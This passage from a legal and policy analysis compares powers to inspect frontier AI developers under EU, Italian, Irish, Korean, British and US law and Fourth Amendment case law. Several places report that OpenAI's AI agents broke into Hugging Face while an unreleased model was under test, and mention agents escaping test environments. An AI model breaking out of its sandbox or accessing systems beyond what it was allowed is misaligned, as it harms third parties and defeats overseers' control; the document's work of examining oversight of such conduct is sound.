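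Article 77 is much less useful for examining a frontier developer. A body may request only what it needs for its own mandate, which has to concern EU law on fundamental rights. An AI agent that breaks out of a test environment may be dangerous without discriminating against anyone, and so may fall outside that mandate. The market surveillance authority does not supervise general-purpose models, so it would not normally hold a developer's evaluations of them. An ombudsman could not use Article 77 to enter a company's offices, examine model weights, or read internal messages that the Act does not require the company to keep. Much of the documentation on high-risk systems may not exist until the postponed duties take effect.

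The breadth of Article 77 is also disputed. In its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment on EU Interpretative Note*, the Irish commission IHREC welcomed parts of a draft EU note on the article, including its support for broad access to documents and for joint investigations, but warned that several sections could unduly narrow these powers in practice.

### Italy and Ireland

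National laws decide who inspects AI systems in each country and how. Italy published its second law implementing the AI Act on October 8, 2026. According to Legal 500's *Diritto Intelligente* (2026), a legal newsletter, the law makes the National Cybersecurity Agency the main enforcer and lets it inspect without notice. The agency already receives reports of cyber incidents and keeps registers of important companies and their suppliers, so it can compare what a company tells it about AI with what the company has told it before.

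However, an inspector in Rome or Milan may not find much. According to the newsletter, most models used in Italy come from elsewhere, and the local office often holds the least documentation. The AI Office has the same problem, because it can enter premises only in the EU and most frontier developers are American. Staff in a European office may be able to open files stored in California, and Article 75a lets officials examine data on any medium. But the article does not specify whether officials can demand access to files held abroad, which the British schedule for Ofcom seems to allow.

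The Italian agency may be most useful with companies that use frontier models rather than those that develop them. Those users remain under national supervision and may have their own records of a model's failures. If an Italian manufacturer had logs of an AI agent acting against instructions, the agency could compare them with the developer's public account without entering the developer's offices.

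Ireland matters more to frontier developers because several American technology companies run their European business from Dublin. The government published its Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill on June 17, 2026. According to a Mondaq article, the Bill would create an AI Office of Ireland, separate from the Commission's office, but leave inspections to existing regulators. Their officers could enter premises, demand records and, in some circumstances, obtain source code. According to another Mondaq article, they could also seize material and access data systems, subject to safeguards such as warrants. Refusing them access to documents would be an offence punishable by a fine, imprisonment or both.

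Article 75a does not give the Commission's officials the power to seize. They may take copies, and may seal records only during the inspection. But the AI Office can ask a national authority to inspect a company on its behalf, and national officials then use their powers under national law. If the Irish parliament passes the Bill as introduced, an Irish officer acting for the AI Office could apparently seize a computer that the office's own staff could not.

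The Bill is weaker on independence and funding. A minister could direct the Irish AI Office to comply with the government's stated AI policies, except when the Office coordinates regulators or decides on fines. An earlier draft would have funded the regulators through a levy on the companies they supervise. The government dropped the levy, so regulators would have to pay for inspections from their existing budgets. The right to demand training logs may be of little use to a sectoral regulator that has never employed anyone able to read them.

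The Irish office's status also caused some confusion, because the AI Act requires each country's contact point to be a market surveillance authority and the Bill does not make the office one. The minister said separate legislation would do so before August 2, 2026.

### South Korea and Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, requires developers of AI systems trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify, assess and reduce risks, and to set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents (Article 32). If the science minister suspects a breach, Article 40 allows officials to demand materials, enter the company's offices or other places of business, and inspect its books and documents. A Korean official could therefore visit a developer to check how it manages the risks of its most powerful systems, which the European Commission cannot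 do under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act.

The Korean law is fairly mild in practice. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which is trivial for any frontier developer. The science ministry also announced that it would impose no fines for at least a year, and that during this grace period it would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of human rights. Officials can enter a company's premises only in Korea, where a foreign developer may keep few relevant records. The law is a useful model of how to write an inspection power for frontier AI, but there is little evidence yet of how well such a power works.

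Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is experienced in testing frontier models but has no statutory power to demand documents, interview staff or enter premises. It examines unreleased models with developers' consent. Such agreements can give its researchers deep access, and a company may speak more freely to a partner than to an inspector. But if a developer withdraws its consent, the institute has no legal means of continuing the examination, and developers with something to hide have the most reason to withdraw.

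On September 14, 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee can only make recommendations, and a government update on AI a week earlier listed no bill on frontier AI. If ministers accepted the idea, they could adapt Ofcom's powers over online services, but they would have to decide whether the new regulator should take over the institute's testing work. Developers might share less with the institute's researchers if their disclosures could lead to a fine.

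## American laws and bills on frontier AI audits

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, so the only American statutes specifically for frontier developers are state laws. These mostly require companies to publish documents and report incidents. When American lawmakers want the records behind those documents checked, they tend to assign the work to a private auditor that the developer hires, whereas Ofcom and the European Commission can demand the records directly.

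### What the states can demand

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a company's written account of how it measures and limits catastrophic risk.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also regularly send the office a summary of their assessments of the risk from using their own models internally. This requirement gives SB 53 an advantage over the EU's AI Act, whose coverage of models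 that a company never releases is uncertain, but the office does not receive the test results behind the summary.

SB 53 lets a company redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must keep the unredacted information for five years, but the law does not entitle the office to see it. The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation and, under California's Government Code, can subpoena documents and witnesses when investigating a suspected breach. California could therefore obtain the logs behind a misleading report once it had opened an investigation, but SB 53 does not let anyone enter a developer's premises.

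New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish annual reports. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The department already sends examiners into banks and insurers, so it has more inspection experience than most state agencies. But the Act does not appear to extend those examinations to AI developers, which would leave the new office dependent on what companies file.

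Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. It is the only one of the three laws that routinely gives an outsider access to a developer's records. Because that outsider is a private auditor, what the state learns will depend largely on the auditor's report.

California added two laws on AI auditors in 2026. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would go further by requiring companies to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. This suggests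 that SB 813 does not yet require developers to hire a verification organization. The recommendations would also let the state order a model to be shut down immediately in an emergency.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal on auditors' access is H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets size categories for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

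A large developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own published framework. The auditor would have a right to all the "materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for the audit. This would cover test logs, incident reports, internal messages and access to staff, which most American inspectors general cannot compel. It could also cover model weights, which the audit provisions do not exempt.

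The developer cannot use secrecy as a reason to refuse access to the material, but it can control how the auditor reads it. It may require the auditor to work on its premises, and may restrict copying and even note-taking. These limits would do a lot to protect weights and hacking transcripts. They would also make it harder to check a long log against a second document, or to show anyone else the evidence for a finding. The bill's audit provisions do not mention legal privilege, so a company would probably still claim it.

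Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and the safeguards in place are good enough, including for models used only internally. This is much more useful than checking whether the company has followed a framework it wrote itself. In the June discussion draft, licensed organizations did both this assessment and the annual audit for all large developers, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The July bill required them only for the biggest companies and opened the annual audit to unlicensed firms.

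The verification organization would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the company at the same time so that the company could not ask for changes before officials saw it. The organization would also have to describe any significant limits on its access. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

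Federal officials would have fuller access to these reports than to the annual audits. The Attorney General and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, could see the full verification report and its supporting materials on request. For the annual audit, one provision gives both officials only a redacted report, while another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version. These provisions are hard to reconcile, but on either reading the Attorney General gets only the redacted audit.

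The public would see redacted versions of both. A company could remove trade secrets, cybersecurity details and information about its risk-prevention mechanisms, among other things, but would have to explain what kind of material it had removed and why. If the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction in a verification report was too broad, the Under Secretary would have to review it within 30 days. The reports would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so a journalist could not obtain the full text from Commerce.

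A company that denied a verification organization access could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. One violation lasting a year could cost up to $365 million, a significant sum even for a very large developer. But the bill's list of provisions that carry this penalty omits the duty to show officials unredacted material. The list does include a subsection that places no duty on developers, the one letting state attorneys general opt in to receive reports, so the omission may be a drafting mistake. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order compliance.

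After an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI might have had to file a report within 72 hours, depending on whether the incident counted as a "loss of control", which the bill does not define. The Commerce Department could then have ordered an extra assessment, in which the verification organization could have read the alerts OpenAI missed and spoken to the people who received them. The department's inspector general could also have read whatever the department obtained.

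The provisions on audits and verification do not let federal officials enter a developer's offices or summon its employees, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan does not mention such a power elsewhere in the bill. The Secretary of Commerce could, however, suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and for renewable periods of 90 days on a full finding. Defying an order could cost the developer up to $10 million a day. But if the developer challenged the order, the Secretary would have to justify it at a hearing, and much of the evidence would come from the developer or from an examiner it had hired.

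In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes independent audits, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far. But it wanted clearer auditing provisions and a guarantee that state laws would remain in force until their federal replacements were ready. As introduced, the bill would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The bill could cancel Illinois's audits before the first one took place, while the federal audits would not be due until at least a year after enactment.

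### The rewrite, rival bills and the midterms

The elections of November 3, 2026 gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

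It would also override only weaker state laws, according to a new summary that Trahan released on November 19 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). This would probably preserve the Illinois audits and leave California free to adopt Newsom's recommendations. It would also answer the main objection that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, raised against the June draft in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). Bullock called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law. Trahan had not released the full text of the new version by the end of November.

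Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, on the same day as Trahan's summary. According to their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would include mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models, and would leave states free to go further. Maloy, a Republican, said the bill would bring in outsiders to check companies' work. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so it is too early to compare the outsiders' access with what the FRONTIER Act would provide.

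Other bills would give more of the work to government. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to the most capable models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which would give the government the most intrusive access of any discussed here, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request.

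Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill's definitions appear to exclude that incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Lieu is also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

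Anthropic has drafted its own bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with Commerce, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Commerce would have to ask a judge to halt a dangerous model. Bullock called the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further. His outline for legislation would place independent evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). That could make it much harder for companies to prepare for an examination, because the evaluators would already be on site.

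Democrats will find it easier to investigate AI companies than to pass these bills. They are four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate, and neither house has the two-thirds Democratic majority needed to override a veto by President Trump. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January must also start again. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel at which neither Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, nor Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center expected a comprehensive AI law within a year.

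### Powers that need no AI law

Congressional committees can already subpoena documents and testimony from private companies. In many House committees the chair can do so alone, without the minority's consent or the president's signature. Senator Ed Markey predicted on election night that Democrats would issue a large number of subpoenas. Lau and colleagues report that AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents is on the party's oversight agenda. It is less clear which committee will take charge. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

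A congressional inquiry could produce revealing documents about a particular incident, but it is a poor way to check safety records regularly, because committees have small staffs, many other subjects to cover and an interest in publicity. They also have no general right to enter a company's premises. In September 2026 Axios reported that Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Hawley is a Republican, so from January he will be in the minority and will generally be able to request records but not compel companies to produce them.

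The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has broader and more durable powers. It can order companies to answer written questions without suspecting a breach, as it did in 2025 with seven companies whose chatbots act as companions. When it investigates unfair or deceptive practices, it can demand documents and testimony, and ask a court to enforce the demand. The state laws make this power more useful for frontier AI. If a developer publishes a safety framework and ignores it, the FTC could treat the publication as deceptive and demand the test results and messages that show what the company did. The FTC would have more difficulty acting against a company that followed an inadequate framework.

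On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The president can now dismiss the commissioners without cause, so an investigation he disliked might end early.

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial capacity for national defence, comes closest to granting a power to enter premises. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from companies, inspect their records and premises, and take sworn testimony when needed to administer or enforce the Act. In 2023, President Biden used the Act in an executive order requiring reports on large training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A new order could restore the reporting requirement and might add inspections,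 subject to the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act has serious drawbacks as a basis for independent inspection. The president decides whether to use it, so he could investigate a company he dislikes and ignore one he favours. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and establish that no other agency has adequate data. The maximum penalty for refusal is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both, which would deter individual employees far more than the company.

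The White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but cannot be enforced in court. Two weeks earlier, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition had warned the Senate that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to reveal, and had asked for mandatory, independent audits.

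### Private auditors or public inspectors

The idea of licensed private auditors draws heavily on the work of Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University who also advised on the California recommendations. With Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, she proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and companies must buy oversight from private regulators it licenses. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked in the Trump White House in 2025, has proposed a voluntary version that gives participating developers protection from some lawsuits. The nonprofit Fathom has campaigned for independent verification organizations, including those in SB 813.

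Their best argument is that few people can judge whether a test would reveal a dangerous capability, and AI companies pay those people far more than governments do. A private auditor can match those salaries more easily and develop its own methods, and competition gives it some reason to improve them. To encourage this, the FRONTIER Act lets each applicant propose its own benchmarks and requires Commerce to revoke the licence of an organization whose methods have become obsolete.

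Governments can still hire or contract specialists, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done. Josh Gottheimer, the Democratic co-sponsor of the American AI Security Act, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reports. His point is strongest for tests of whether a model could help build biological or nuclear weapons, because examiners may need classified knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer.

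It is also unclear whether anyone is ready to conduct these audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that third-party audits in a proposed federal framework rely on methods that do not yet exist. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told the panel covered by Keith that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure. Without established methods, customers cannot easily tell a good audit from a bad one, which weakens the case for a market in audits. Public inspectors would also have trouble judging whether safeguards are adequate, but they could compare a company's public statements with its logs without new evaluation methods.

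The private model is faster once it is running, but it would be slow to start. A verification organization under the FRONTIER Act could change its tests more easily than an agency could amend a regulation, and it would have to report within seven days if it found that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer held. However, Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have to hire a verification organization only within a year of the first suitable one being licensed. Even if Commerce issued that licence on the day its rules were due, assessments might not begin for about 18 months.

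The European Commission sent its first formal requests to model developers less than a month after its powers took effect. That is evidence that a public body with a simple power to demand records can act quickly, although the Commission had two years to prepare after the AI Act's adoption. Public bodies can also be slow for reasons largely unrelated to their legal powers, such as a lack of money or a minister who does not want a dispute with an important company.

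The argument over capture is the most serious. The Institute for Law and AI has argued against letting developers choose their auditors. An auditor that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient, and an experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that changing who selects and pays them makes a difference. The problem could be worse in frontier AI, because only a handful of companies would count as very large developers under the FRONTIER Act. A verification organization with four potential clients would have a strong reason to avoid a reputation for harshness.

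The bill offers some protection against this. For the annual audit, the auditor and developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the findings. Commerce would write conflict-of-interest rules for verification organizations. It would also have to revoke an organization's licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the organization had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives auditors a good reason to report problems in writing. But the developer could still replace a strict auditor with a more agreeable one, and the organization would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe it had failed to foresee.

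Supporters of private auditing can reply that governments are open to capture too. Trump's dismissal of inspectors general in 2025 strengthens Brundage and colleagues' argument for spreading the work among several auditors. But under the FRONTIER Act, all of those auditors would need licences from an Under Secretary whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, so a hostile administration could also put pressure on them.

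The Commerce Department could assign a private auditor to each company, instead of letting developers choose their own, and pay the fees from a levy on the industry. This would address much of the Institute for Law and AI's objection while preserving the higher salaries and specialist skills that Hadfield's approach depends on. Companies would probably object that an assigned auditor might also work for a competitor, and strict confidentiality rules could only partly address that concern.

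Peter Wills defends official supervision in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*. Under such supervision, staff could follow up something odd in a company's files even if no audit plan had anticipated it. Under the FRONTIER Act, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This also raises a question of legitimacy, because the bill would have an assessor hired by the company make the first political judgement about how much risk of mass death is worth accepting for a useful product.

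The two models also differ when a developer withholds a file. A verification organization could record the refusal in its report and refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could seek a penalty or a court order, but the file might no longer exist by the time a court ruled. A public inspector with entry powers like Ofcom's could apply for a warrant to enter the premises and retrieve the file.

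## What courts have ruled on entry and document demands

An American inspector would probably need a warrant more often than Ofcom does. The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and it protects companies as well as people. The Supreme Court applies it leniently when an agency demands documents from a company in writing, but much more strictly when officials want to enter the company's premises.

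### Demands for documents in the United States

The lenient rule comes from a dispute about newspaper wages. A federal official demanded payroll and interstate business records from two publishers to find out whether they were breaking the law on pay and working hours. The publishers argued that the law did not cover them and that a court had to decide whether it did before they handed anything over. They also objected that the official was searching for violations without having charged them with any.

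The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling, Wage and Hour Administrator* (1946), rejected both arguments. Nobody had tried to enter the publishers' offices, so the justices found no actual search and considered only whether courts could order the companies to produce records. Courts can do so if Congress has authorised the investigation for a purpose within its powers and the documents are relevant. The agency must describe what it wants and may not ask for more than the inquiry needs. Justice Frank Murphy dissented because he thought judicial officers, not administrators, should issue subpoenas, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling (1946)*.

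An agency therefore does not have to prove that a law covers a company before it demands the records that would settle the question. This would be useful in AI, where most American laws and bills apply only above a threshold. If a developer claimed to have trained its model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the agency could demand the training-run records and check.

Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), a case that looks even more like AI oversight. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered a group of salt producers to stop certain pricing practices, and they had filed reports showing their compliance. About four years after those reports, the commission demanded detailed new ones, without any evidence that the companies had resumed the practices. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that even if the commission was acting only from "official curiosity",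 agencies have a legitimate right to satisfy themselves that companies are obeying the law. A demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant.

If Congress authorised an agency to check how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, test logs, incident reports and lists of people who can open the model files would clearly be relevant, and the agency could describe them in a few lines. The agency could ask a developer that published a safety framework last year to show that it still follows the framework, even without a tip-off or an incident.

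The company's best objection would usually be that the demand was too broad. In *Oklahoma Press* the Court cited a case in which the FTC had claimed unlimited access to tobacco companies' papers and lost. But it also cited a case in which courts had enforced a demand for all of a company's letters, telegrams and account books over 15 months. A demand for the messages OpenAI's security staff exchanged in the weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face would be narrower than that. A demand for every message anyone at OpenAI had ever sent would probably fail.

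The timing of an objection also matters. The U.S. Supreme Court held it against the salt producers that they had never asked the commission to narrow or clarify its order. Companies have no privilege against self-incrimination. An executive cannot withhold the company's records on the grounds that they would incriminate the company or the executive, although the Fifth Amendment lets a person refuse to answer incriminating questions in an interview. Companies can raise separate objections based on trade secrets and legal privilege.

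If no statute covers frontier AI, a developer can challenge the agency's authority. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) discusses President Biden's order under the Defense Production Act, section 705 of which also allows subpoenas. Critics argued that the Act was about production, not restriction, but Bullock and colleagues found that argument legally dubious. No court had settled the matter when President Trump revoked the order. A law that named frontier developers and their safety records would make the critics' argument much harder to make.

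A court can also block a demand because of the agency's motives. In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan, of the federal trial court in Washington, blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a group that had reported on advertisements appearing next to extremist posts on the platform X. She found that the demand was probably retaliation for that reporting. Her ruling was preliminary, and Media Matters is not a technology company, but an AI developer that received a demand soon after its executives had criticised the government would certainly cite the case. An inspector who followed a published schedule would be much less vulnerable to a claim of retaliation.

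It is less clear that any of these rulings would support a demand for a copy of the model weights. One of the salt producers warned that if the FTC won, it could next make car companies file automobiles along with their reports. Jackson called the example extravagant and agreed that the commission's power stopped well short of it. Weights seem closer to the automobile than to a report about it. However, Jackson was interpreting what the FTC's statute meant by a report. If a statute expressly covered weights, the company would have to argue instead that the demand was unreasonable because the file is so valuable and easily stolen.

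### Entering business premises

Norman See refused to let a Seattle fire inspector into his locked warehouse without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court ruled in his favor. LibreTexts' *Administrative Searches*, a textbook chapter, quotes the Court's reasoning that a businessman, like someone at home, has a right to be free from unreasonable official entry.

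In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a workplace safety inspector arrived for a routine inspection of an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho, and the owner turned him away. The Court held that the inspector needed a warrant, even though Congress had authorised such inspections of almost every employer in the country. The agency could get one without suspecting the firm of anything, by showing that it had picked the firm under a general plan based on neutral criteria. This is called an administrative warrant, which a court issues for a regulatory inspection and which requires less justification than a criminal search warrant.

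The U.S. Supreme Court has made an exception to the warrant requirement for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners can expect less privacy. In 1982 five New York police officers walked into Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his licence and his record of vehicles. He had neither. They copied identification numbers from cars and parts in the yard, found that some were stolen, and arrested him. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the majority upheld the search although the officers had no warrant.

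It set three conditions for inspecting a closely regulated business in this way:

- The government must have a substantial interest behind the rules it is enforcing.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make those rules work.
- The statute must do the job of a warrant, by telling owners to expect inspections for specific purposes and by limiting inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

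A Los Angeles ordinance required hotels to record details about their guests, keep the records for 90 days, and show them to any police officer on demand. An operator who refused could be jailed for six months. In *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the requirement to show police the records on demand, by five votes to four, because operators had no chance to put their objections to a neutral decision-maker before facing punishment.

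The majority also refused to treat hotels as closely regulated. It noted that the Court had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It said all four posed a clear and significant risk to the public, whereas hotels were not "intrinsically dangerous". Rory Little wrote on the legal site SCOTUSblog that the Court appeared to be restricting the exception for closely regulated industries to intrinsically dangerous ones.

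### Is frontier AI closely regulated?

A government lawyer would first argue that the ordinary work of developing AI can be dangerous, whereas a hotel becomes dangerous when a guest misuses it. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing a model, which is a routine part of its work. Developers also publish assessments of how their own models could contribute to a catastrophe, so it would be difficult for them to claim that their products are no more dangerous than a hotel.

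The AI industry's youth would not rule out the exception for closely regulated industries either. When the U.S. Supreme Court approved warrantless inspections of mines and quarries, it said it would be absurd if a new industry such as nuclear power could never qualify merely because its regulation was recent. It repeated the point in *Burger*. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in *Patel*, noted that lower courts had applied the exception far more widely than the Supreme Court had, including to pharmacies, nursing homes and barbershops.

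Danger alone does not make an industry closely regulated. Burger had to hold a licence, pay a fee, keep a record book and display his registration number, and he could face criminal penalties. New York had regulated junk shops for at least 140 years. A frontier developer needs no licence to train a model, and the states' transparency laws give it no reason to expect inspections of its premises. In *Patel* the Court found that business licences, taxes and hygiene rules were too ordinary to make hotels closely regulated. The transparency laws are more specific to AI than those rules were to hotels, but they impose far less supervision than gun dealers face.

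For now, the case against warrantless searches of a frontier developer's offices seems stronger, and a court would probably reject one. Congress could change that by regulating the industry more heavily. The doctrine is strange in this respect, because it lets the government reduce a company's constitutional protection by passing more laws about the company. Stanford Law School's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) suggests that this reasoning is circular.

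Even a closely regulated developer could rely on the three conditions in *Burger*. The government would easily meet the first, because preventing mass casualties is at least as substantial an interest as reducing car theft. Necessity would be much more contentious. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted surprise inspections of junkyards because stolen parts pass through them quickly, and a developer can delete logs even faster. But the Court rejected Los Angeles's similar argument that notice would give hotels time to falsify their registers, because an officer could guard the register until a hearing or get a warrant without telling the hotel.

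Inspectors cannot physically guard a cloud storage account. An agency could order the company to preserve its logs, as Ofcom can, but this depends on the company obeying. Surprise is easier to justify when inspectors want to watch what people do. For example, a day's warning could ruin a check on whether engineers leave model files open to colleagues who should not have access. The Court accepted the same concern about mines, where stopping to get a warrant might alert the operator.

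The last condition should be easy for a careful drafter to meet. The Los Angeles ordinance let police search any hotel as often as they liked, which left room for harassment. By contrast, the Court has upheld a law that required at least four inspections a year. Because there are so few frontier developers, a statute could require quarterly inspections of all of them and specify which records and systems inspectors may examine. Officials would then have no say over which company to target.

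State officials might face tighter limits under state constitutions. In *People v. Scott* (1992), New York's highest court rejected, under the state constitution, the warrant exception for closely regulated industries that the U.S. Supreme Court had applied in *New York v. Burger*. If New York wanted its new AI office to make surprise visits under the RAISE Act, it would be safer to provide for warrants.

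### Warrants and licences

An inspection law that provided for administrative warrants would make most of this argument unnecessary. Inspectors would ask to come in, and in *Barlow's* the Court expected the great majority of businesses to agree. If a developer refused, a judge would check that the visit was within the statute and followed the agency's plan, or that the agency had specific evidence of a violation. The judge could issue the warrant without warning the company, so the inspectors could return unannounced.

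Requiring an administrative warrant would hinder inspectors very little. They would have to publish a neutral inspection plan and occasionally wait for a judge, but the agency would avoid years of litigation over whether AI, like mining, can be inspected without a warrant. An administrative warrant is also easier to get than the warrants available to Ofcom or an American inspector general, which require evidence of a violation. Inspectors who only want records would not need to enter the premises. The U.S. Supreme Court suggested in *Patel* that officers could issue an administrative subpoena on a simple form, provided the business could contest it before a neutral decision-maker.

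Congress could go further and make access a condition of a licence. The Court approved a warrantless inspection of a gun dealer's premises partly because he had accepted a federal licence knowing that inspectors could examine his records and stock. In *See*, it also declined to question licensing schemes that require an inspection before a business may open or sell a product, and left any challenges to be decided case by case.

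Nuclear regulation shows how much access a licence condition can require. Under 10 CFR 50.70, the holder of a reactor licence must allow the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to inspect its records, premises and activities, and must provide free office space for the commission's staff on request. The resident inspectors who work there get the same immediate access as regular plant employees, provided they identify themselves and follow security and safety rules. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The commission moves resident inspectors to another site after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

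Resident inspection resembles the "employee-like access" Dario Amodei has proposed for evaluators inside AI companies, but resident inspectors are public officials, and a plant cannot withdraw its consent without risking its licence. That threat is probably more useful than a power to force entry, because a government that can suspend a developer's licence to train models does not need to find the right office or server on the day of an inspection.

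AI developers hold no such licence. The FRONTIER Act would license the organisations that verify developers' work, but not the developers. A law licensing developers would have to define the activity it covers, which is easier for a reactor on a fixed site than for a training run that a company could move between data centres. The access conditions would need to relate to that activity. A condition that let inspectors read everything at Google because one division trains frontier models would invite a legal challenge.

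### Business premises in Europe

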